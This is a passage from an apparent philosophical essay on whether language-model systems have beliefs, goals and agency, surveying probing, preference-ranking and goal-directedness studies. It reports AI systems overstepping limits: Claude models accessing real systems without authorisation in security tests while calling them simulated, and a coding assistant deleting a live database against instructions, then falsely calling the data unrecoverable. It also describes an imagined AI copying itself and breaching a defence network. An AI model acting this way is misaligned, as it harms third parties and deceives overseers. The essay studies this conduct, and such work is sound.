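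The third model, SmolLM3-3B, responded to suggestions in exactly the same way however the researchers worded them, apparently because it always adopted the suggested answer. It had no stable opinion about the questions, even though its behaviour was consistent. Consistency across wordings is therefore good evidence of belief only if the answer also withstands pressure unrelated to the truth.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

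Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They often use a *linear probe*, a simple formula fitted to the activations to predict some fact. List cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models represent where places are and when events happened, and that these representations persisted when the prompts changed.

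A probe can show that a model's activations contain information without showing that the model uses it. A circuit that detects wet ground also carries information about the weather, but we need not suppose that it has beliefs. Altering the activations is a better test of whether the model uses the information. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues on how a chatbot represents its user. Probes could identify how the model represented the user's age, gender, education and social class. Chen and colleagues could then control these representations by shifting the activations in the direction that a probe picked out. Boddy and Joseph also cite work that used similar techniques to make models more truthful.

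If a model has an internal state that tracks the user's age, and altering that state changes the model's replies, the state does much of what a belief about the user's age would do. It is less clear that the same method can find beliefs in general. If most of the false sentences in a probe's training examples were also unusual, the probe might learn to detect unusual sentences and would then fail on a familiar falsehood. Even a probe that worked on every known example might detect what people commonly say is true rather than what the model takes to be true. To tell which it detects, researchers would have to know what the model believes in cases where the two differ, which is what they were using the probe to find out.

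### Preferences that fit together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals in 23 language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

They then tried to summarise all the choices with a *utility* for each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model prefers. Because the choices varied a little, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

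Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities are 2 and 1, and both variances are ½, the model should choose *x* with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

This summary is accurate only if the choices are consistent. A model that preferred a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot could not rank the three. Random choices would produce such cycles in a quarter of all triples, but Mazeika and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% for the largest models. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, as they should under decision theory. Linear probes predicted the utilities from the models' activations, and were more accurate in larger models.

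Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

The consistency is real, but it is weaker evidence of goals than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, so if a model always picks the first option, its two answers cancel out and it counts as indifferent. This partly hides how sensitive models are to the order of the options. More capable models also tended to have more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. A model could rank outcomes consistently because it has learned how such comparisons usually go, without tending to bring about the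 outcomes it ranks highly.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities affect less constrained choices by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. However, they were still answering questions about preferences rather than acting on them.

### Do the preferences motivate anything?

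Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the ranking experiment on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The rankings were again coherent. They predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type.

They then offered the outcomes as rewards. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, supposedly for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version of the prompt this was an outcome the model had ranked highly, and in the other it was one that the same model had ranked low. Three other language models judged which piece of work was better without knowing about the rewards. Zhou and Ackerman also made other changes to the prompt, to check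 that the models could do better or worse work when something prompted them to:

| First version of the prompt | Second version of the prompt | How often the judges preferred the work from the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward that the model ranks highly | Reward that the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Does not urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
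| Success will fund something harmful | Mentions no sponsor or cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well improved their work, so they were not already doing their best. Nor did they ignore the story about the sponsor, since their work got worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Developers had probably trained models to avoid these harmful causes. So training can make a described consequence affect the quality of a model's work, but a model's own ranking of outcomes did not have this effect.

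This is the strongest evidence against treating the rankings as goals, but the rankings may still have some influence. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The preferences seem to carry over to situations like the original questions, where the model again has to compare outcomes and recommend one.

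Models' stated preferences can also differ from their choices in games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models' answers to direct questions suggested more concern for others and for the environment than their moves in strategic games, where they favoured their own payoff more strongly. Estimating the models' preferences and their imperfect decision-making together improved predictions, so some of the difference may come from poor play rather than different aims. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a wider "knowing-doing gap". For example, a model may correctly explain that two players should take turns, then fail to take turns when it plays.

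### Does a model use its abilities fully?

A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, which says nothing about its goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

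(actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and the model can measure well enough to reach 17 cm if it takes care. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A less capable model that could reach only 16 cm would score 1 if its towers averaged 16 cm.

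Everitt and colleagues tested each part of the task separately to find out what a model could do. In one part, the model had to estimate the height of a single block. Each measurement was typically off by about 10%, so a good estimate required averaging many measurements. The researchers then combined the results in simulations to predict how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests.

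In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, most did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Before building a tower, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got a reading of 11.32 cm for one of them, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it didn't take any more and built a poor tower.

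In a person, we would call this laziness or weakness of will. Everitt and colleagues found that it was fairly consistent, since the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. They also tested persistence by having a tower of blocks collapse partway through, after which the model could rebuild it or give up. The order was similar there, although the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

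But a model that stops measuring early may have another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. The experiment measures commitment to the goal in the prompt, so a low score could mean that the model has weak goals or that it has strong goals other than that one. Success is ambiguous too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goal may still be helpful because helpfulness serves that goal.

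The models in this experiment are now several generations old, and some newer ones persist for far longer. Anthropic has since investigated agents that kept working on a task for 10 to 34 hours when they should have stopped.

### What did the models believe about their surroundings?

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It had based this explanation on what the models said they believed, and it withdrew the explanation in September.

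The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn this conclusion about only 1%. The model could recognise the evidence, but its earlier actions and writing affected how it interpreted that evidence.

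Anthropic then returned to the moment before the model committed to a harmful plan, added signs that the systems were real, and ran the model again many times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of runs with or without the added signs. If it had been acting because it believed the target was simulated, doubting this should have made it more cautious.

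A defender of the July explanation could answer that the added signs changed what the model wrote more than what it believed. When researchers asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it said they might in 17% of runs with the added signs and in 10% without them. A plain statement that the target was live on the public internet did stop it from taking that route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

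Anthropic also examined the model's activations with a tool that translates them into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 steps in which the model called its surroundings simulated, the translation indicated that they were real. These translations might reveal a belief that the model did not express, but they can contain fabrications, and Anthropic considers the evidence weak.

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently in another of the incidents. It recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic made several changes to the record of what the model had seen and measured how often it continued to interact with the company's system:

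| Change to the record | How often the model continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining interaction after the notice consisted of reading pages or data, without changing anything.

### What does the explanation predict?

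Training explains some of this. Anthropic trains its models on many tasks that reward completion, many of them in simulated surroundings. Such training would probably lead a model to keep trying and, when in doubt, to conclude that its surroundings are simulated. Training also predicts differences between versions of a model. A version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained on more tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits had an average score for biased reasoning of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

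But this description gives us no reason to expect Opus 4.7 to ignore evidence that the company was real and respond to a notice about permission, whereas an explanation by belief and goal does. If the model was trying to complete its task and already believed that it had permission and that the company was real, then only evidence that it lacked permission should change what it does. The notice and the user's message had different sources and wording, but both had an effect because both were about permission. Bennett thought that we are justified in talking about beliefs in this kind of case, because no simpler mechanism obviously explains both effects.

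Training probably also taught the model to respect refusals of permission, so a full enough description of training would probably predict the same results, but nobody has such a description. Anthropic looked for a cause of the biased reasoning in its training data and did not find a definitive one. The researchers could explain the model's behaviour by a belief and a goal after reading one transcript and asking the model some questions, and they could test that explanation the same way they would test an explanation of a person's behaviour.

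The same explanation works less well for Mythos 5. Its goal of finishing the task predicts its behavior better than its stated belief does, and the goal seems to have influenced the belief. People also reason this way when they want something badly enough. Other results look less like human psychology. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder to stay within the limits of the task was the last thing in the prompt, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. An intention to stay within the limits would be of little use if it faded after three steps, so the result is better described as the model continuing the pattern of its recent text.

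Hours of persistence did not always reflect a strong goal, and could make a model look far more determined than it was. Another model in the incidents kept working after its assigned target had shut down. After Anthropic edited the instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, it always gave up within four steps of discovering the shutdown. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work.

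In simulated versions of the incidents, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They may have been acting on that belief, or they may have produced the statement to justify an action they were already likely to take. To find out which, researchers would have to change the belief and see whether the action changes, as they did with the older models.

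### Is it an empirical question?

At the IVADO symposium in May 2026, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. According to Facal's summary, she described them as sophisticated statistical systems that reproduce patterns in language, and argued that behaving like an agent does not show that a system has the capacities that make agency possible. She thought the more immediate danger was that people would treat them as agents and trust them too much.

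List takes the opposite approach and quotes Levinstein and Herrmann's view that whether AI systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". Training rewards a model for predicting text, not for having true beliefs. But an accurate internal picture of the world may help it predict text, just as an accurate map helps a person plan a trip from Prague to Toronto. If so, training could produce states that function as beliefs even though nobody designed them. For List, if attributing beliefs to a system successfully explains what it does, that is evidence that it has them, in the same way that the success of physics is evidence for gravity.

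Hattiangadi's warning about behaviour has good support. Anthropic took a model's statements at face value in its July explanation and had to withdraw the explanation within weeks. Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences in language models, but Zhou and Ackerman found that such preferences did not motivate better work, so anyone who had inferred goals from the preference rankings alone would have made a wrong prediction.

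Her denial is harder to support. Calling a model a statistical system describes how it came about and what its calculations are like, but doesn't rule out that some of its states track facts and guide what it does. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that some do. The results for Opus 4.7 also show more than a general resemblance to an agent, because they show which evidence changes its actions and which does not. Hattiangadi could answer that a belief requires more than a state with the right causes and effects, such as an understanding of what the belief is about. In that case, no experiment of this kind could settle the matter, because the disagreement would be about what a belief is.

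*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) raises the more practical objection that words like "belief" and "planning" add no mathematical or mechanical detail to a description of a network's calculations, and may draw attention away from them. This is correct, but it applies equally to people. Saying that the programmer believes the bug is in a certain file adds nothing to a description of her neurons, but it is useful because it predicts what she will do without that description. The experiments suggest that such predictions about language-model agents are often good within a single task, especially predictions about what the agent takes its situation to be. Predicting how a model will act in another setting from its stated values is much less reliable.

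## Should one concept cover natural and artificial agents?

We can sometimes explain a coding agent's next edit by a belief and a goal, much as we would a programmer's. This doesn't settle whether the two are agents in the same sense, or whether we only borrow the word for machines, as when we say a laptop is asleep. Some people think agency is a matter of function, so one concept covers both. Others think machines are agents only in a manner of speaking, and others that artificial agency is a separate kind with its own concept. Agency could also be a profile of capacities that systems have to different degrees.

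### One concept, defined by function

One argument for a single concept is that calling something an agent helps us predict its behaviour, because we expect an agent to keep pursuing its goal when circumstances change. *Mind Everywhere* defines an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals, and applies this to cells, organisms, people and social groups. It takes from the psychologist William James the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve a goal by different means, and adds that this ability comes in degrees. Calling a group of cells goal-directed therefore doesn't imply that the cells think like a person. *What does it mean to be an agent?* also treats agency as observable in a system's overall behaviour, although it is about natural agents.

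Scientists also need a word for machines that do more than ordinary instruments. A microscope helps a scientist observe and a robot arm helps her intervene, but she decides how to use them. Van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, describes systems for quantum computers that detect errors and correct them immediately, though at the time these had worked only in simulations. Van Lier thinks "agent" explains the role of such systems better than "instrument" does, and uses objections to the word to set standards that a good account of artificial agency should meet.

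Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, make a similar argument about an AI system that organises a poetry reading. Someone has to choose the venue and the guests, and work out what to do if dates clash. If the user never thought about these questions, the simplest explanation is that the system decided them. Unlike a coin toss, which can also settle a question nobody has thought about, the system can look for a bigger room when more guests accept.

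The view that agency is functional is strong as an account of what agents do. Its weakness is that it leaves us to choose how finely to describe a function. A thermostat shares a bacterium's function if that function is keeping a variable within limits, but not if it is keeping oneself in existence.

### Agents in a manner of speaking

We often use psychological words without meaning them literally, as when a gardener says that the roses want water. Hattiangadi denies that language models have beliefs or intentions, which suggests that we should understand talk of AI agents in the same way. Barandiaran and Almendros, who compare ChatGPT to a library that talks, explain why the illusion of agency is so convincing. People can hold an imaginary conversation with an absent friend by making up the friend's side, and they do some of the same imagining when a chatbot supplies the words.

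A common argument for this view is that artefacts get their purposes from outside. Facal reports that Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people use AI, based this argument on Aristotle's distinction between nature and craft. In that distinction, natural beings have an internal source of purpose, while an artefact has the purposes of whoever makes or uses it.

The argument seems to conflate where a system came from with how it works now. People bred sheepdogs to herd, but a sheepdog that circles a flock is still acting. If chemists built an exact copy of a bacterium, it would be an artefact, but it would swim, feed and divide like a natural one, and it would be odd to say that only the natural one acts. Korosec-Serfaty could answer that the copy now has an internal source of purpose, whatever its origin. But then the objection to current AI systems is that they lack such a source, as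 the biological view holds, rather than that people made them.

An AI system's purposes are also not simply its maker's. Arbel and colleagues trace a system's goals to its training data, two kinds of further training, the provider's instructions, the user's request and the surroundings. These can conflict, and nobody fully controls the result. So the goals may not be the maker's or anyone else's, but that doesn't show they are the system's own in the biological sense.

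Another argument is that only a conscious being can act. The philosopher Patricia Gautrin discussed it at the IVADO symposium using David Chalmers's example of a *philosophical zombie*, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. If agency requires experience, the zombie is not an agent, even though it behaves like one. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that reaching for a bicycle feels different from being blown towards it by the wind, though their own objection to artificial agency does not depend on consciousness.

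But that feeling may be how people know they are acting, rather than what makes them count as acting. If the programmer had a zombie twin that read an error message, revised its plan and repaired the software, we could explain each step without mentioning experience. Requiring experience would also exclude the bacterium, unless bacteria are conscious.

Chai and Railton distinguish experience from *access consciousness*, which is representing one's own mental states and using those representations to guide thought and action. They see little reason to think current AI agents have experiences, but think a system that builds a model of itself might have the beginnings of access consciousness. Access consciousness is a more plausible requirement for reflective agency than experience is, because it affects what a system can do. Experience may still be essential to other questions, such as whether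 anyone can wrong a system by switching it off.

### Do shared words mislead?

Even if neither argument succeeds, using one word for people and machines may lead to false conclusions. Audrey Durand, a computer scientist at the symposium, noted that researchers have long spoken of "training" models without implying that machines learn as people do. She thought words like "wanting" and "deciding" cause more confusion now that the systems behave much more like people.

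A 2025 case cited by Arbel and colleagues shows the difficulty. An AI coding assistant deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to leave the system unchanged. It then falsely reported that the data was unrecoverable. Saying that it lied implies that it meant to deceive, but it may only have produced a plausible sentence about deleted databases. If we call the deletion a malfunction, we may look for a faulty line of code, even though the assistant may have deleted the database as a step towards completing its task.

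Barandiaran and Almendros suggest a more careful vocabulary, in which machines carry out *operations*, individuals perform *actions*, and *task* is a neutral word for what either can do. This is useful in sentences about both people and software. But a washing machine also carries out operations, so the vocabulary doesn't explain why the coding assistant needs closer supervision.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think it matters whether we call something an agent because the answer changes how we treat it. If we think a cat likes pushing things off tables, we stop leaving mugs there. If we thought a language model was an agent like us, we might trust it with responsibilities instead of merely relying on it and checking its work. The danger is real, but it comes from the words "like us". Biologists call bacteria agents, and this leads nobody to trust bacteria with responsibilities. It seems enough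 to say which conclusions the word "agent" supports. Calling a coding system an agent gives us reason to expect it to try another route when one fails, but not to expect it to feel guilty about its mistakes.

Avoiding the word may not prevent the confusion. Korosec-Serfaty reported research suggesting that making a system more transparent or explainable can strengthen the impression that it reasons in ways it doesn't. The ethicist Alexis Morin-Martel described the opposite danger, that people who often interact with convincing machines may start to doubt whether the humans they talk to are agents.

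Critics also risk holding machines to standards that people do not meet. Sebo made this point about goals that come from outside, and Longin makes a similar one about Davidson's theory, since most of what people do each day is automatic. If one automatic response showed that a machine was not an agent, it would show the same about a driver changing gear. But the driver can stop and think about how she drives, even if she rarely does. A fair test would check whether a machine has the same capacity, which does not follow from the fact that people often fail to use theirs.

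### A separate kind of agency

Floridi describes systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence", while Barandiaran describes them as "intelligence without agency". Barandiaran and Almendros take Floridi to mean that an agent must be able to perform certain actions without direct outside control, so software can be an agent without understanding anything. They object that this doesn't distinguish actions from mere information processing, and that Floridi can't adequately explain why such capable systems lack intelligence. In their view, the intelligence is largely that of the many people whose writing the model learned from.

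Floridi and Barandiaran and Almendros use different standards for both "agency" and "intelligence", so their slogans are less opposed than they sound. A coding agent has both properties if we use Floridi's standard for agency and Barandiaran and Almendros's for intelligence, but neither if we use the stricter standard for each word. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which word should have the demanding meaning. Barandiaran and Almendros have a practical reason for choosing "agency", since they think that calling these systems agents misplaces human responsibility.

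The best argument for a separate concept is that artificial systems combine features that never occur together in nature. A coding agent can write a good explanation of its own mistake but doesn't have to eat, and its operators can make a hundred copies of it or restart it from an earlier point. Concepts made for animals are based on the assumption that these things do not happen. But "artificial agent" would be a poor name for the new kind, because besides language-model agents it would cover robot vacuum cleaners, which have bodies and cannot be in two rooms at once, and the bacterium that chemists built.

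### Seven dimensions and three levels

Chai and Railton avoid having to choose a single definition. They treat each agent as a point in a space with seven dimensions, each of which may be continuous:

- *Representation*: detecting and representing the surroundings, its own state and its possible behaviours.
- *Goal-directedness*: having or acquiring goals, and using internal resources to pursue them.
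- *Expectation*: combining representations and goals to estimate the value of each possible behaviour.
- *Decision-making*: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of such estimates or other criteria.
- *Planning and self-monitoring*: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
- *Learning*: noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
- *Autonomy*: doing all this without outside control.

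They call these a "functional kind" because the capacities work together. For example, a system can't estimate the value of a behaviour without goals and representations, and it can't learn in this sense without expectations. They place nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches, which only start one of a few fixed responses, at the bottom. Human agents have further capacities, such as reflecting on themselves and using norms to regulate what they do.

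Chai and Railton themselves discuss robot vacuum cleaners, people and AI agents. The five cases fit their dimensions roughly as follows:

| | Thermostat | Bacterium | Robot vacuum cleaner | Programmer | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | One temperature | Whether sugar is increasing | Map of a room, dust | Very rich, includes herself | Rich, mostly limited to its prompt and training |
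| Goal-directedness | One fixed kind of goal | A few inherited goals | One kind of task | Many goals, which she can revise | Assigned task, with sub-goals it forms |
| Expectation | None | None | Little | Yes | Some |
| Decision-making | Fixed rule | Simple rule with chance | Chooses when and where to clean | Yes | Yes |
| Planning and self-monitoring | None | None | Simple routes | Over years | Over many steps, with lapses |
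| Learning | None | Hardly any | Learns the room | Throughout life | Mostly within a session |
| Autonomy | Only at its one job | Complete, but over little | High at its one job | High | High within a task |

On these dimensions, the bacterium ranks below the vacuum cleaner and is closer to the thermostat than to the programmer. Someone who thinks that agency depends on self-maintenance will say that the list leaves out the most important dimension. If we added it, the bacterium would score higher than any of the machines. Chai and Railton chose capacities that help solve problems, which is reasonable for their purpose, but the choice of dimensions largely determines which systems look alike.

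Sebo's scheme has fewer parts. *Minimal agency* requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. *Intentional agency* adds beliefs, desires and intentions. *Rational agency* adds the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons. The bacterium and the vacuum cleaner plausibly reach the minimal level, while the thermostat probably falls short because it adapts so little. The programmer reaches the rational level. Sebo connects the two higher levels more closely with moral status and responsibility, so the language-model agent's level bears on whether it has either.

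Some artificial agents are hard to place on a ladder of agency, where each level requires the ones below it, because they don't have the capacities in the usual order. They can criticise their own reasoning and revise a plan in response, which looks like rational agency, but people still dispute whether they have desires at all. A profile that lists each capacity separately can record this uneven mixture.

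### Natural agents differ too

The ladder works better for animals, because evolution built later forms of agency on earlier ones. In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello distinguishes goal-directed, intentional, rational and normative agents. He traces these from reptiles through mammals and great apes to humans, who regulate what they do by shared norms. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), he describes psychological agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to reach them and monitor how well their behaviour is working. The four types differ in how they regulate themselves. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), Tomasello suggests that AI researchers who want more human-like models could learn from this evolutionary series.

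*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* accepts that agency has levels but argues that there is no reason to start them with reptiles, since many fish and some invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. It adds that psychological agency always presupposes a living organism. Tomasello's scheme leaves out bacteria, which Barandiaran and colleagues treat as a paradigm case of agency.

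There is no single agreed concept of natural agency to extend to machines or withhold from them. A concept broad enough to cover both a bacterium and a person has to be based on something they share. If that is only the flexible pursuit of goals, coding agents will be hard to exclude, but if it is self-maintenance, current ones don't qualify.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object that talk of degrees hides the difference between having agency and having only some of its features. They are right that people often need a yes or no, for instance when deciding whether a system may sign contracts. But different decisions need different thresholds. The cat meets the threshold for its owner to move the mugs, but not the one for signing a lease. The main strength of the profile view is that it lets us ask which capacities a decision requires, although someone still has to defend each threshold.

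### Which thing is the agent?

All four answers assume we have already identified which system we are asking about. With an animal, we can usually do this by its body. For example, if one of two cats pushed a glass off the table, it was the one whose paw touched the glass.

With a language model, there are several candidates. Suppose a property website uses one model to negotiate for both sides of a sale. In one conversation, the model tries to get the seller the highest price. In another, at the same time, it tries to get the buyer the lowest, and the buyer has told it privately that she could pay £320,000. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review most of the candidates:

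| Candidate | How many agents are negotiating? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model, meaning its design and trained weights | One, with conflicting goals | It stays the same during a conversation but behaves very differently across conversations |
| The hardware running the model | One or more, depending on the chips | One chip can serve many conversations, and one conversation can move between data centres |
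| The model as it runs in one conversation (a *virtual instance*) | Two | The agent ends if another model takes over |
| The whole conversation, whichever models take part (a *thread*) | Two | The models have only the transcript in common |
| The character the model presents (a *persona*) | One or two, depending on whether we count across conversations | The same character can have conflicting tasks |
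| The model with its tools, memory and task | Two | Separate loops can share notes or tools |

It seems best to count two negotiators. Each one's behaviour makes sense given a single goal, while a single agent would be trying to raise and lower the same price. They also have different information. A person negotiating for both sides would know the buyer's limit while bargaining for the seller, which is why we would worry about a conflict of interest. Here, the limit is in only one of the conversations. If the website gave both loops access to the same notes, it would be less clear that there were two agents.

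Counting conversations raises the question of what connects the parts of a single conversation. A model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next. He concludes that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that the steps have a much richer connection, because the model stores intermediate results as it processes each token and later steps draw on them. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the step at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier steps, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of these links carry something like an intention. When researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyme for a line ending in "grab it", a pattern representing "rabbit" was active before the model began the second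 line, and it shaped the words leading up to the rhyme.

If a different model takes over halfway through the line, it can't use the first model's stored results, so it has to calculate its own from the transcript and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two successive minds, whereas Chalmers prefers the thread, which survives the change. If the same model moves to another server, it recalculates nearly the same states, so Beckmann and Butlin think one virtual instance may continue.

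This is a good answer to Birch, but long tasks complicate it. When a summary replaces a coding agent's earlier history, the same model calculates its states from a different text, and any plan the summary leaves out may be lost. The agent's commitments survive this change mostly through the memory that the program maintains. The whole loop therefore seems better than the model's internal states alone for explaining what a coding agent does over several hours.

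A persona can have a real basis inside a model and predict how the model will behave in many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers could strengthen or suppress this behavior by shifting the model's activations along one direction. In another study, researchers had models play 275 roles, and for one model four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between the roles.

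But recognising a character is different from identifying an agent. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) argues that people might reliably recognise Claude's character without knowing which model, process or larger system they are dealing with. Readers can likewise recognise a newspaper's style without knowing who wrote the article. A shared persona might explain why both negotiators in the property sale are polite, but not why one asks for more money and the other offers less.

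### Copies, companies and shared goals

Arbel and colleagues start from the needs of the law. In their imagined case, set in 2030, a man lets Claude, an AI system, improve his home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and the resulting set-up illegally uses a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies could count as eighteen agents, or perhaps as one.

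They propose counting agents by their goals, and explain why with identical twins, Anna and Betty. People blame Anna whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them separately. But if each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily take the blame for Betty, and the law has to treat them as one agent.

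On this approach, the seventeen copies might count as one agent, while the two property negotiators would count as two. The approach suits deterrence but is less useful for explaining the break-in, because investigators still need to know which copy chose the contractor's network and what information it had. Beckmann and Butlin cite a proposal to count language models at different levels in different contexts, which seems right here. People likewise count a football team as one club or as eleven players without having to decide which count is the real one.

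Groups of people offer a precedent for agents without a single body or mind. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group's attitudes can't always be read off those of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their company should buy a rival only if the purchase is both affordable and legal:

| | Affordable? | Legal? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
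| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each of a company's directors has consistent views, the majority view can be inconsistent. To act coherently, the company must sometimes adopt a view that most of its directors reject. Chai and Railton add that a company can outlive its members, own property that none of them owns, and be held responsible for breaking the law. They think AI agents could similarly be accountable without having a unified self.

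If companies are agents, then an agent need not have its own stream of experience. This doesn't show that agency can exist without any conscious beings, because a company's directors are conscious and understand what they are voting on. A language-model agent has no such members. Someone could reasonably accept that companies are agents and still think that their agency depends on the agency of people.

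A common goal doesn't make a group agent either. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* distinguishes the individual agency of great apes from the shared agency of humans, who can form a joint goal and regulate one another's behaviour in pursuing it. By this standard, seventeen copies that each follow the same instruction are only acting in parallel. They are closer to being a group agent if they divide the work, check one another's results and correct a copy that goes wrong.

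Arbel and colleagues would let the law draw the boundary. People would own an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems ran, and every official act would need a secure digital certificate so that courts could trace the act to the owners. Because the corporation would hold the money and computing power that its AI managers need, the managers would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Badly organised corporations would run out of resources. The certificate could work even if the managers had no lasting goals, because it only has to connect an act with an owner. But the incentives would deter an AI manager only if losing resources affected what it did from one task to the next, and the evidence that current language models have such lasting goals is weak.
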